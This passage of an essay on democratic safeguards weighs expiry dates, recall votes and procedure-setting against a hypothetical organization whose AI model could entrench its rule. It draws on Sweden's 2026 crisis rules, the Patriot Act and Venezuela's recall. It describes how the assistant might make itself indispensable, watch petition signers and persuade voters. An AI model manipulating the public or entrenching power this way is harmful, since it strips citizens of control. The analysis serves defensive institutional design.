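Sweden's new crisis rules use both. Johansson (2026), in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*, reports that parliament gave them final approval on 11 November, despite criticism that a future government might abuse them. According to the Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)*, parliament can give the government special powers in a serious peacetime crisis by a qualified majority, and can revoke them at any time. The government can also issue emergency rules before parliament approves them, but Piratpartiet Stockholm (2026), the local branch of the Pirate Party,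 notes that these lapse if parliament doesn't then approve them. Emergency rules also can't change the constitution or the election law, so a government can't use the crisis to rewrite the rules for removing it.

Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes routine. After the attacks of September 2001, the U.S. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. The organization could make renewal routine by making itself hard to replace. If only its systems could run the hospitals after five years, voters might renew the charter just to keep the hospitals open.

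A ruler can also make it hard for people to withdraw their consent. Venezuela's constitution lets voters petition for a vote to remove the president halfway through the term. Voters forced such a vote in 2004, and Hugo Chávez won it with 59%. But a legislator had published the names of the people who signed the petition. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues found, in *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), that the earnings of people identified as Chávez's opponents fell by about 5%. In 2016, the electoral authorities suspended a petition against Nicolás Maduro before it could lead to a vote.

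The Venice Commission says that the executive must hold every referendum the law provides for, and that voters or parliament should be able to reopen an earlier result after a reasonable time. The duty to hold referendums is of little use if the organization controls the body that schedules votes, and a permanent charter would violate the rule on reopening results.

Fixing the dates of withdrawal votes in advance would be safer, because nobody would have to sign a petition that the assistant might see. A separate body would need its own staff, money and computers to run the votes. The country would also need enough trained people and alternative systems to run its public services, and it would need police who don't take orders through the organization's AI. Otherwise the organization could lose the vote and stay in power, as Pinochet might have done in 1988 if the other commanders had backed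 him.

### Who approves the procedure

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the auditors and the length of the quiet period. If voters choose them, the organization's assistant can influence that vote too. If experts choose them, someone has to choose the experts. Holding another vote to approve the procedure would raise the same problem again.

The Venice Commission faces the same difficulty, since it advises countries to put constitutional rules about referendums to a referendum. More helpfully, it advises against writing rules for one particular vote. It recommends making changes to the basic rules at least a year before they apply, after wide consultation and with broad agreement. People who write rules before anyone has proposed a charter don't know which side the rules will help, which gives them some of the impartiality that Rawls wanted from his veil of ignorance. But an organization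 that plans far ahead could start influencing the rules before it announces the charter.

Sweden adopted its two-thirds rule under the older, weaker one. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports a final vote of 284 to 61. The votes in favor came from 81% of the 349 members, so the new rule also met its own two-thirds requirement. The Sweden Democrats had requested a referendum on it, which needed the support of 117 members, but the Riksdag reports that only 70 voted for one. A rule that meets its own requirement has more support than one that doesn't, but meeting it doesn't show that the support was independent, because an organization with a sufficiently persuasive assistant could get 81% for a procedure designed to help it.

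No procedure can prove its own fairness from the beginning, so the ability to correct mistakes matters a great deal. If someone proposes a bad charter, a very careful procedure might permanently approve it 5% of the time. A weaker procedure might approve it 20% of the time, but let people vote every five years on whether to keep it, with an even chance of ending it each time. Over fifty years, the careful procedure would lead to an average of 2.5 years of bad government, and the weaker one to 2 years.

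This depends on people still being able to say no after living under the charter. If the organization used its years in power to cut its chance of losing each vote from 50% to 10%, the weaker procedure would lead to an average of 6.5 years of bad government, and the careful permanent vote would be safer.
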